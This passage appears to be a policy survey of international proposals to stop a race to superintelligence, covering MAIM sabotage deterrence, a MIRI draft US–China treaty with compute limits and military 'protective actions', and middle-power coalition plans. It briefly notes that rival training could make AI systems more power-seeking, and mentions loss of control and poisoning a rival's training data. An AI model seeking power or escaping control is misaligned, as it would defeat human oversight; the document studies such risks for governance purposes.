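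A state could raise C by threatening its rival's wider economy or armed forces. Specialists would call that a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act unlikely to succeed, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the act succeeds. Abecassis warns that punishment is usually more likely than denial to escalate. Fear of losing control of superintelligence lowers G, so MAIM would deter a cautious government much more easily than one that expected to stay in control.

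Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that sabotage would stop a government determined to proceed whatever the consequences. They expect even such a government to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. They think it might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for automated research. They hope to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can check on one another properly.

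Threats of sabotage may become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms, better chips and better methods for training across many sites might eventually let a developer do without a large data centre, which would leave no obvious target for sabotage. They therefore think MAIM could only slow the most advanced projects for a while, which would be worth something if people used the time to make AI safer.

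Even that benefit is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that governments in such a standoff would train AI systems to police and outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power, a tendency that makes advanced AI dangerous. They can't say whether deterrence would make things better or worse overall, because governments might also train AI this way in a race.

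### Protection and escalation

In Mueller's classification, a government that fears sabotage can protect its project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival that it has nothing to fear. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, favours reassurance and would have states hold back on protection. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite approach for Washington, with hardened sites, secrecy and a commitment to massive retaliation. They consider it risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM, and it would preserve the chance of an American victory.

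Weak security that lets a rival government sabotage an AI project also helps thieves copy its models. A state can't easily leave its projects vulnerable to Beijing while keeping everyone else out.

Strong protection may be worse for stability, though. If defenders blocked cyberattacks and covert sabotage, perhaps with the help of AI, rivals would lose their milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would then rest on missile threats alone. A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would have ample proof of its intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't specify those steps, but the milder options would mostly have failed by then.

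The target may also retaliate at any level of escalation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, a 2018 US policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk before sabotaging an American project, and Washington might doubt that China would go through with it. Covert attacks carry a further risk. Rendall and colleagues note that a government unaware that an enemy had already compromised its systems could overrate its chances in a military confrontation.

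Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives governments warnings and steps to use before war. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looked more favourable when they wrote in September 2025 than it does now. The later attacks on Iran led to a long war, and inspectors still cannot see the enrichment sites. MAIM is supposed to keep rival projects visible, but the use of force made Iran's programme harder to monitor.

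The choice between sabotage and restraint also depends on which game the states are playing. Katzke and Futerman see a problem of trust that reassurance can solve, like the "Trust" case that Roussel and colleagues model. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. In that model the two countries actually sabotage each other, year after year if the game repeats, whereas successful deterrence would mean that they rarely had to.

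Two-country models leave out states such as Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leading projects. An understanding between the United States and China to advance together would do little to reassure a government that expected to fall behind both.

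American analysts have begun to discuss attacks by the United States on a rival's AI project if the United States risks losing the race. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes wrote that the US government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Critics widely called the idea reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry's title omits that Stokes proposed only considering strikes, and only in that scenario. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably apply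 his reasoning to American data centres, since the United States is in the lead.

Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues for using threats to protect AI projects. They suggested that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM, by contrast, depends on leaving AI projects vulnerable, so a government can't fully commit to both.

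### How likely it is to work

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has split the argument into three claims and assigned each a probability. For simplicity, the leader is the United States and the state threatening sabotage is China.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
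- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens. Delaney doesn't list the probabilities of the other outcomes, but they can be calculated from the same figures.

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
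| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 17% |

The last row is the most dangerous, because two nuclear powers would be in open conflict over a project that neither was willing to give up. On these numbers, the chance of reaching that point would be 40% if China acted. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them matter. If each of the three claims had an 80% chance, the whole sequence would have a 51% chance.

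The estimate also leaves out cases where the threat works without being carried out. Delaney notes that if Washington expected China to act and expected to back down itself, it might decide not to race, or at least not openly. That would be MAIM's best result, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

To judge whether governments *should* want MAIM, Delaney compares a joint slowdown under threat with an American race that China doesn't interrupt and with a war that turns nuclear. Someone who thinks researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks they probably can, or who strongly objects to sharing the future with the Chinese government, may not. This disagreement leads to conflicting advice on whether to put data centers in remote places and leave them vulnerable, or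 to harden them and promise severe retaliation.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis accepts that states will act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but would set the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chipmaking or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Other states would then have much longer to notice a violation and respond, but people would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for this approach, since they think inspections could support earlier and more precise limits. They also say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

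An early line is hard to impose by threat alone. American and Chinese companies already run very large data centres, so either government would be threatening facilities like those on its own soil, and it could hardly expect the other to shut them down while it kept its own. To make the demand credible, it would have to accept the same limit and let the rival's inspectors check. The two governments would then be negotiating most of the terms of a treaty.

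## A US–China treaty built to withstand holdouts, November 2025

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and other researchers at MIRI published a draft AI treaty, with articles modelled on nuclear and chemical arms control. They assume that the United States and China would lead it, and they designed it to keep working if some other countries stayed out, provided those countries were much weaker in AI than the two leaders.

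### Terms for members

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest allowed outside monitored data centres, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Its owner could run experiments, but a banned run would be impractically slow, at least until better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

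An Executive Council governs the treaty, and at first only the United States and China sit on it. Both must agree to any new policy, and either can veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China disputes its status. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

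The Council members pay the regular budget, which makes joining cheaper for small countries. But the other members can only suggest amendments, and the Council decides whether to adopt them. A government such as India's might well stay out for that reason. Scher and colleagues would allow other powerful states onto the Council, though each would add another veto.

### How outsiders could damage the treaty

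A holdout that built superintelligence would defeat the treaty's purpose. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also expects several lesser harms from holdouts, and the draft includes some measure against each.

| Harm | Main response |
|---|---|
| An outsider tries to build superintelligence | Deny it chips, then disrupt the project |
| The cost of monitoring outsiders discourages small states from joining | The largest economies join first and pay for the early work |
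| A member moves forbidden research to an outsider's territory | Ban members from assisting such research anywhere |
| Researchers emigrate and take their expertise with them | Keep them legally bound abroad, and fund safer work at home |
| Outsiders' cheaper AI services undercut members' firms | Ban imports of those services |
| Outsiders improve chips and algorithms, so dangerous training needs less hardware | Lower the compute limits |
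| Members fear that an outsider will win and abandon the treaty to race | Stop the outsider's project before they do |

Lowering the limits is the weakest of these responses, because it tightens the rules for members but doesn't bind the outsider whose research made the change necessary.

Companies outside the coalition would also lobby their governments against joining, because they could make huge profits by approaching superintelligence and would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone. The team worries that this attitude could spread to more careful companies that have to compete with them.

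### Chips, services and researchers

The treaty's first priority is denying chips to outsiders, because most of the other dangers shrink if outsiders have little hardware. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with the technical body tracking each sale, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, and even a sale between members would need American and Chinese consent, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A chip factory could supply a rival project for much longer than the few years that chips last.

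The controls also extend well beyond AI. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Withholding all these chips would be a far more powerful penalty than withholding AI chips alone, but it would also hurt ordinary people in holdout countries and the companies that sell to them. The draft doesn't specify how readily the technical body should give permission.

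American export controls already deny many of these goods to China. Under the treaty, China would help enforce the controls instead of trying to evade them, and holdouts could no longer turn to China's chip industry as an alternative supplier.

Scher and colleagues would still let outsiders rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used it for banned training. Members could end this access if they needed to put more pressure on outsiders.

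The main reward for joining would be the right to own and run AI chips under supervision. Poorer members would also get access to the coalition's clusters for socially useful work. These benefits would appeal most to countries with few chips of their own, and less to a government that wanted to train a frontier model, since membership would forbid it.

A ban on importing outsiders' AI services would protect members' companies from rivals that skip safety work. It should be easier to enforce than a ban on goods designed with forbidden AI, because a government can block a foreign service. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also restrict raw materials for outsiders' AI industries.

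Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, hosting or publishing banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a holdout country to continue such work would risk arrest. The number of people involved is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

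The paper cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for the gentler side of this policy. Well-paid jobs at home would make it more expensive for a holdout to recruit researchers. Threats of arrest would work less well on those who had already left for good, because a holdout could refuse to extradite them.

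Intelligence agencies would look for projects that these measures had failed to prevent. The draft encourages but doesn't require members to monitor outsiders. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each member country.

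Countries outside the treaty have not agreed to admit inspectors, so they could refuse these inspections without breaking a commitment. Each inspection also needs the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

### Protective actions

If a dangerous project continued anyway, members could take "protective actions" under Article XII of the draft. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or disable or destroy its hardware by military force. In an emergency they could skip the earlier steps.

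A member needs credible evidence to act, but not advance permission from the Council. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the danger as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

The Council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself. A version of the article published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, also requires a report to a conference of all the members, which would at least make an abuse harder to hide.

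These powers are much broader than they first appear, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A holdout that trained a similar model could therefore become a target, even if it was only trying to build a good chatbot.

Scher and colleagues put the threat in writing because they think a clear warning will deter more projects. MIRI doubts that deterrence will always be enough, since the promise of unlimited power may attract some leaders so strongly that no threat would stop them. The coalition would then have to make the project impossible. The coalition's threat would be more credible than the mutual threats in MAIM if the target were a weak state that could not retaliate. It would be much less credible against a nuclear-armed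 holdout such as Russia.

### Whether pre-emption counts as self-defence

Article XII bases protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with a few exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report it to the Security Council immediately.

Training a model is not an armed attack, so MIRI's claim depends on anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that has not yet happened. Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter allows this, and those who think it does usually require the attack to be imminent.

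In a discussion with Daniele, Hammouri and colleagues, Maryam Jamshidi uses a strict test under which an attack is imminent only if it leaves "no moment for deliberation". The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, interviewed by Middle East Eye, thinks no reading of imminence could cover the 2026 attacks on Iran. According to the same article, imminence requires clear evidence that a state intends to strike and only a short time to prevent it.

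The requirement of intent is a serious problem for MIRI, whose main fear is that a developer will lose control of its AI. A government that takes this risk may not intend to attack anyone. The law has a separate plea of necessity, for averting a grave and imminent danger, and it fits an accident better. But under the rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, that plea cannot excuse aggression.

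MIRI could reply that waiting makes no sense if nobody could resist a finished superintelligence. Some lawyers take a broader view of imminence. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, for example, defends Israel's action as a lawful response to an imminent attack, although Iran had no nuclear weapon. Even so, a coalition would need evidence that a particular project was about to produce something catastrophic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft therefore presumes the worst of anyone who exceeds the limits, but a treaty cannot impose that presumption on a state that never signed it.

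Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered a closely related case in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* in 2024, and concluded that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about AI research in general. A project that most governments believed could cause human extinction would be a stronger case for such a finding, but it would still be a new case without settled law.

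The next test is necessity, which requires force to be a last resort. Requiring sanctions and diplomacy first helps to meet it. The exception for emergencies is harder to defend, because AI training can be so fast that a government might call almost any large run an emergency. Milanovic also argues that attacking during negotiations is hard to justify as necessary, so a coalition would weaken its case if it attacked a holdout while still talking to it.

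Proportionality limits the force to what the defence requires. Disabling a few server halls would be easier to justify than a wider bombing campaign, but even a narrow attack could affect civilians. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres, for example, disrupted banks. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes those strikes as probably the first direct military attack on a major American cloud company. Under the draft, members would keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would reduce such damage. Holdouts would have no duty to do the same, so attacking their data centres would probably endanger civilians more.

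Governments have not accepted a general right to destroy a dangerous technology before anyone uses it. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, which Israel called anticipatory self-defence (Lieber Institute, *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*). The reaction to the U.S. and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 was more divided. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) calls it a war of aggression and cites a consensus of experts, but some Western governments responded mildly or supportively. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) argues that the attack was justified.

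The American government's arguments for attacking Iran would be hard to reuse against a holdout's AI project, because a holdout that was only training a model would not be fighting anyone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the threat was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, which would then strike American bases, according to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, later argued that the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran, in a statement quoted by Open Legal Blog Archive (2026).

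The coalition would have better legal options than self-defence. The Security Council can authorise force, and China and the United States, which both have vetoes there, would be on the same side. They would still need the votes of other members and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. Consent is another exception to the ban on force, so members could argue that a state that signed Article XII had accepted protective actions against itself. They could not use that argument against a state that stayed out, which is the case the article most needs to cover.

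Some sabotage may not count as force. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations don't, including corrupting the data a rival uses to train its AI. An operation meant to coerce a government could still break the separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The coalition's milder measures are therefore much more likely to be legal than an air strike, but less likely to stop a determined government.

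### Leaving the treaty

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and claim that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording borrowed from older arms treaties. During those 12 months, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines under supervision. After it leaves, it can face protective actions like any other non-member.

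The disarmament matters more than the length of the notice. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours, and 1,000 could in about 12 days. A country that kept its data centres could therefore break the limit on the day its notice expired.

To protect members from an outsider that catches up, Finke recommends only four months' notice, the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, and a country outside the treaty has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. A member that gave notice when the outsider began building its data centre would be free to resume training by the time the outsider was ready.

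| | MIRI's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| What happens to the leaver's chips | It gives them up or disables them | It keeps them |
| Problem addressed | A member leaves in order to race | An outsider overtakes members that are still bound |
| Remaining danger | The leaver refuses to disarm | The leaver starts a new race |

Finke's four-month figure does not include time for detection. If members took two months to notice the construction, the outsider would have a two-month head start. But the fastest *planned* data centre of a gigawatt or more, roughly the power use of a large city, would take 12 months to build, leaving members plenty of time.

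The calculation also assumes a limit close to what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. MIRI's limit is far lower. An outsider with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in less than two weeks, and might be able to house the chips in an existing building. Members would then get very little warning from construction, so four months' notice would be too long to protect them.

Under MIRI's terms, a member that saw an outsider catching up could not solve the problem by leaving, because it would remain bound for a year and then have no large clusters with which to compete. Members are supposed to stop the outsider instead, so the withdrawal terms depend heavily on protective actions that may be illegal or fail.

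If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke cites as a relative success the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and allowed no exit for about 14 years. Members might still be able to leave in an extreme case, because the law of treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw when circumstances change fundamentally. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress might qualify.

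MIRI's terms have the opposite weakness, because a government that has decided to race has strong reason to keep its chips, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to surrender them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They left these out to keep the draft's deterrents to a minimum. Such switches would make leaving much harder, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

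### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept it

The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to accept one in 2025. They expect this to change as leaders learn more about the danger, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and information exchanges.

MIRI describes one plausible situation in which the treaty might begin, where one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. But hesitation may not hold a treaty together for decades. If the less worried government later decided that it could control superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to cheat or leave, and inspections could reveal this but not prevent it.

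Critics in Washington object to the basic bargain. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published before MIRI's draft, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States would give up its lead while rivals caught up or cheated. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, or would give foreigners enough access to check their AI.

MIRI's draft avoids the argument over definitions, because inspectors would mostly count chips and measure training runs. But access is still a problem, because a developer that wanted approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to let the technical body's staff see all its training code and data. The draft forbids inspectors from taking the data away, but they could still remember a useful method. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks and the loss of the American lead to avoid a worse race.

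American courts might also reject part of the plan. McBride and Thierer warn that limits on AI could restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some research would invite a challenge on those grounds. US law already treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

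China's leadership would have to enforce limits against companies that local officials value for growth and prestige. During the clean-air campaign of the 2010s, some local governments disabled pollution monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. MIRI's draft would put American inspectors in the large data centres, so it doesn't rely entirely on Chinese regulators. Small clusters are a bigger problem because those with fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, according to Scher and colleagues. The Chinese government would also have to let citizens report secret projects to foreigners and leave the country safely, which it may find harder to accept than inspections.

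Both countries would lose some of AI's future benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep today's models, and that the technical body could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction far too great a risk to take for faster progress. That argument is persuasive if the risk is anywhere near 10%, but a government that thinks the risk is much lower will see a halt that could last decades as a huge sacrifice.

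A shorter commitment might attract such a government. Finke's agreement would end after five years unless members agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. But Finke acknowledges that with any fixed time limit, companies could spend the final years preparing to race again.

If either superpower still refused to join, the draft treaty would lose most of its power over other countries. A coalition without the United States would lack the country that designs most AI chips. If China stayed out, holdouts would have another possible chip supplier, and the largest AI project outside the treaty would belong to a nuclear power with a Security Council veto.

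## Pressure from a coalition without the superpowers, December 2025 to August 2026

Some researchers have planned for a coalition that starts without the United States or China. Its first members would be middle powers, meaning states that have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the two superpowers in frontier AI. The coalition would then press both superpowers to accept limits.

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens have drafted an agreement for this purpose. Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. A second plan, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site, in 2026. Under that plan, European states would push for joint control of the world's AI chips and warn that, as a last resort, they might fire missiles at data centres.

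### The bet on a friendly superpower

Amadori and colleagues based the agreement on their earlier forecast, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). It begins with automated AI research, after which the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Unless an agreement prevents it, the superpowers will probably race to get there first. Amadori and colleagues expect the race to end in one of three ways:

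- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- Someone loses control of a powerful AI system, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.
- The superpower that is behind realises it will lose and attacks while it still can.

An attack is more likely if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader cannot hide its work, because the follower then knows when it has its last chance to attack. MAIM's defenders, by contrast, want rivals to see more of each other's projects.

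So far, the United States has not pulled away from China, partly because Chinese labs learn from American models. This doesn't refute Amadori and colleagues, who are describing a later stage, when a leader might keep its best systems to itself. The superpowers also may not see the race this way. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, both are divided internally over what winning would mean and whether the contest will end in a military confrontation.

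Amadori and colleagues think no middle power can stop the race alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but its red lines would be "hazy and terminal". Nobody would know exactly where they lay, and the only response to crossing one would be catastrophic.

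A middle power could instead ally itself with one superpower, a choice that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. It would then have to respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer force it to.

Suppose the chosen superpower has a 60% chance of winning the race and an 80% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions. The ally's chance of keeping its sovereignty is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31%. Staying neutral might be no better, because a war or an uncontrolled AI would harm neutral states too. If the winner, whichever it was, had a 50% chance of respecting a neutral state, that state's chance would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%. In this example, the middle power would gain much more by helping to stop the race than by choosing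 the right side.

Others favour an alliance with a superpower over a coalition without one. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued American partner rather than a vassal, even though it depends on American technology. Allies get advanced AI without paying the full cost of developing it, but they have few options if the superpower's priorities change. Forethought, a research organisation, advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain with the United States while it needs their help to beat China. The United States might no longer need them once it had superintelligence, so they would have to secure concessions before then that it could not later withdraw.

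### The middle-power agreement

Amadori and colleagues suggest that coalition members themselves accept the limits and inspections in articles IV to IX of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. They add a way to put pressure on countries that refuse.

Members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, the penalties would increase from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

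The agreement would set out the red lines in advance, along with the penalty that all members would impose together for crossing each one. If one country alone sanctioned the United States, Washington could concentrate its retaliation on that country. Joint action is meant to spread the retaliation across the coalition, and publishing the rules beforehand lets a superpower know what will happen if it continues.

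In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by treating the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This raises the same legal problems as MIRI's draft. Members also could not get Security Council approval, because both likely targets have vetoes.

Amadori and colleagues expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because members can trade with one another and outsiders lose more markets. Eventually, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated from the rest of the world. But the first superpower to join would have to stop racing toward superintelligence while its rival was still free to continue, so it would need to be confident that the coalition could soon stop the rival.

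### The 20% threshold

The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of the world's population. Until then, a government can show it is willing to join without angering the superpowers or paying for sanctions that are too weak to work. Amadori and colleagues chose these thresholds because they think a coalition of that size would put real pressure on a superpower and that middle powers could form one by themselves.

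The shares below use rounded 2025 figures for GDP at market exchange rates (International Monetary Fund) and population (United Nations).

| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU and India | 21–22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
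| EU and the whole African Union | Just over 20% | 24% | Yes, narrowly |

The EU narrowly misses the GDP test but has just over a quarter of the people it needs. India alone would make up the population shortfall. Without India, the signatories need about 1.65 billion people from other countries. Even if all the rich democracies in the table joined, the coalition would still need four of the most populous developing countries, because the three largest would leave it slightly short.

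A coalition without the EU would struggle with the GDP test instead. India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, Australia and Indonesia together produce only just over 20% of world output. The result can also depend on how GDP is measured. Adjusting for local prices lowers the EU's share to about 14% and raises India's to about 8%. The EU and India together would still pass, but the EU and the African Union might not.

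The population test would make it harder for a few rich countries to present their interests as the world's. But neither test measures a coalition's power over AI. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force with ASML but without TSMC or the South Korean memory makers. A coalition of chipmaking countries could have far more power over the superpowers and still fail the population test.

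A coalition with 20% of world output would also be smaller than the American economy, which produces about 26%. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model of trade penalties with retaliation, outsiders start to join only once more than half of the other states have joined. The model assumes identical states, so this threshold doesn't translate directly into a share of GDP, but it suggests that a coalition with 20% may be large enough to start the agreement without being large enough to attract more members. If the EU and India were already members, American membership would raise the coalition's share of world output to about 48%, while Chinese membership instead would raise it to about 38%.

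### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

MSADS proposes much tighter control. A new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier AI chips at a few monitored sites and develop safe AI there. Member states could run that AI for approved uses, under quotas that took account of population and need. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries, some of them recent enemies, under a common authority in 1952. The organisation could cut off members that broke the rules. Members could also act without it. A vote of perhaps 30% of them could shut down dangerous computing clusters remotely, and in an extreme case a single state could attack a site. The sites would be in remote places to limit casualties.

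The author wants to control how countries use AI as well as how they develop it, because even countries with equally good AI might race to automate their economies and armed forces. A government that insisted on human oversight could then fall behind one that didn't. The author also fears that a simple pause would let the least careful developers catch up in secret.

Under the voting rule, any 12 members of a 40-member organisation, however small, could shut down a cluster in the United States or China. This would help protect members if someone took over the organisation, but it would also give both superpowers a strong reason not to join.

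The author proposes five steps for Europe, which other willing states could also take:

1. Work out the details of this and competing strategies now, so that governments have a plan ready if the politics change.
2. Start a coalition that others can join, perhaps with only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It could run a shared AI laboratory, like the physics centre CERN, and use its members' positions in the chip supply chain to bargain for access to safer frontier AI.
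3. Protect French and British nuclear forces against future AI-assisted attacks on submarines and command systems. France could bring back land-based missiles, possibly on mobile launchers in other European countries.
4. Build international agreement that developing AI past certain points outside a shared framework threatens every country.
5. Decide what would justify intervention, and announce in advance how Europe's response would escalate.

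The thresholds in the fifth step would be deliberately vague, so that governments could judge each case without having to attack just to protect their credibility. Possible triggers include AI that does a substantial share of AI research, a country disclosing too little about how it uses its chips, and a lead that is becoming hard to reverse. The response could escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, and then to missile strikes on AI facilities.

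The middle-power agreement takes the opposite approach, with fixed red lines and penalties. Ambiguity suits a large coalition much less well than a single government such as France's, which can decide privately what it would do. Dozens of members would have to agree during a crisis on whether a superpower had crossed a line they had never defined. Fixed lines and penalties avoid that argument, but a superpower could stop just short of each line.

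If the leading powers haven't accepted joint control by the time AI does much of AI research, the author suggests a second-best option. The United States would lead a democratic alliance that pooled its chips and researchers in one very large project. The project would pause at about that point so that safety research could catch up, and the best AI tools could help design a stronger international system.

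This is close to Amodei's allied lead, but adds a pause that could last only as long as the lead. MSADS also warns that a coalition with a large lead might prefer to use it to win, which could lead China to escalate. This warning applies directly to the second-best option.

The author is also unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm. They are least confident about trying to change public opinion in other countries, which could look like foreign interference and harden opposition. They think France probably wouldn't start applying this kind of pressure until AI was already doing much of the work of AI research.

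### "Coercive cooperation"

MSADS draws on *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler about pressing a rival into an arrangement that benefits both sides. Drexler thinks advanced AI could design and help build defensive weapons and inspection systems good enough to keep both rivals secure. Governments keep racing because they don't believe this is possible, their armed forces are organised to win, and they don't trust each other.

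Drexler illustrates the idea with payoffs for two powers. If both choose defensive security, each gets 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, each has a chance of either result. On these numbers, a power would need more than a 97.5% chance of winning to prefer the gamble to cooperation.

A power still has a reason to cheat, because it can increase its payoff from 95 to 100 by seeking dominance while its rival cooperates. Inspections with a 5% chance of discovering the cheating could cancel that gain, if discovery led to an evenly matched race, worth zero on average. Such a low chance is enough only because Drexler assumes that winning is worth barely more than cooperating. He acknowledges that the figures reflect material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an enemy. A government that valued victory at 200 would be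 deterred only if discovery were more likely than not.

Drexler also uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a warning and a threat. A warning describes what a government would do anyway in its own interest, such as defending its territory against an invasion. A threat commits the government to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out when the time comes. Warnings are easier to believe and less provocative, so Drexler would mainly warn rivals about the dangers of the arms race itself.

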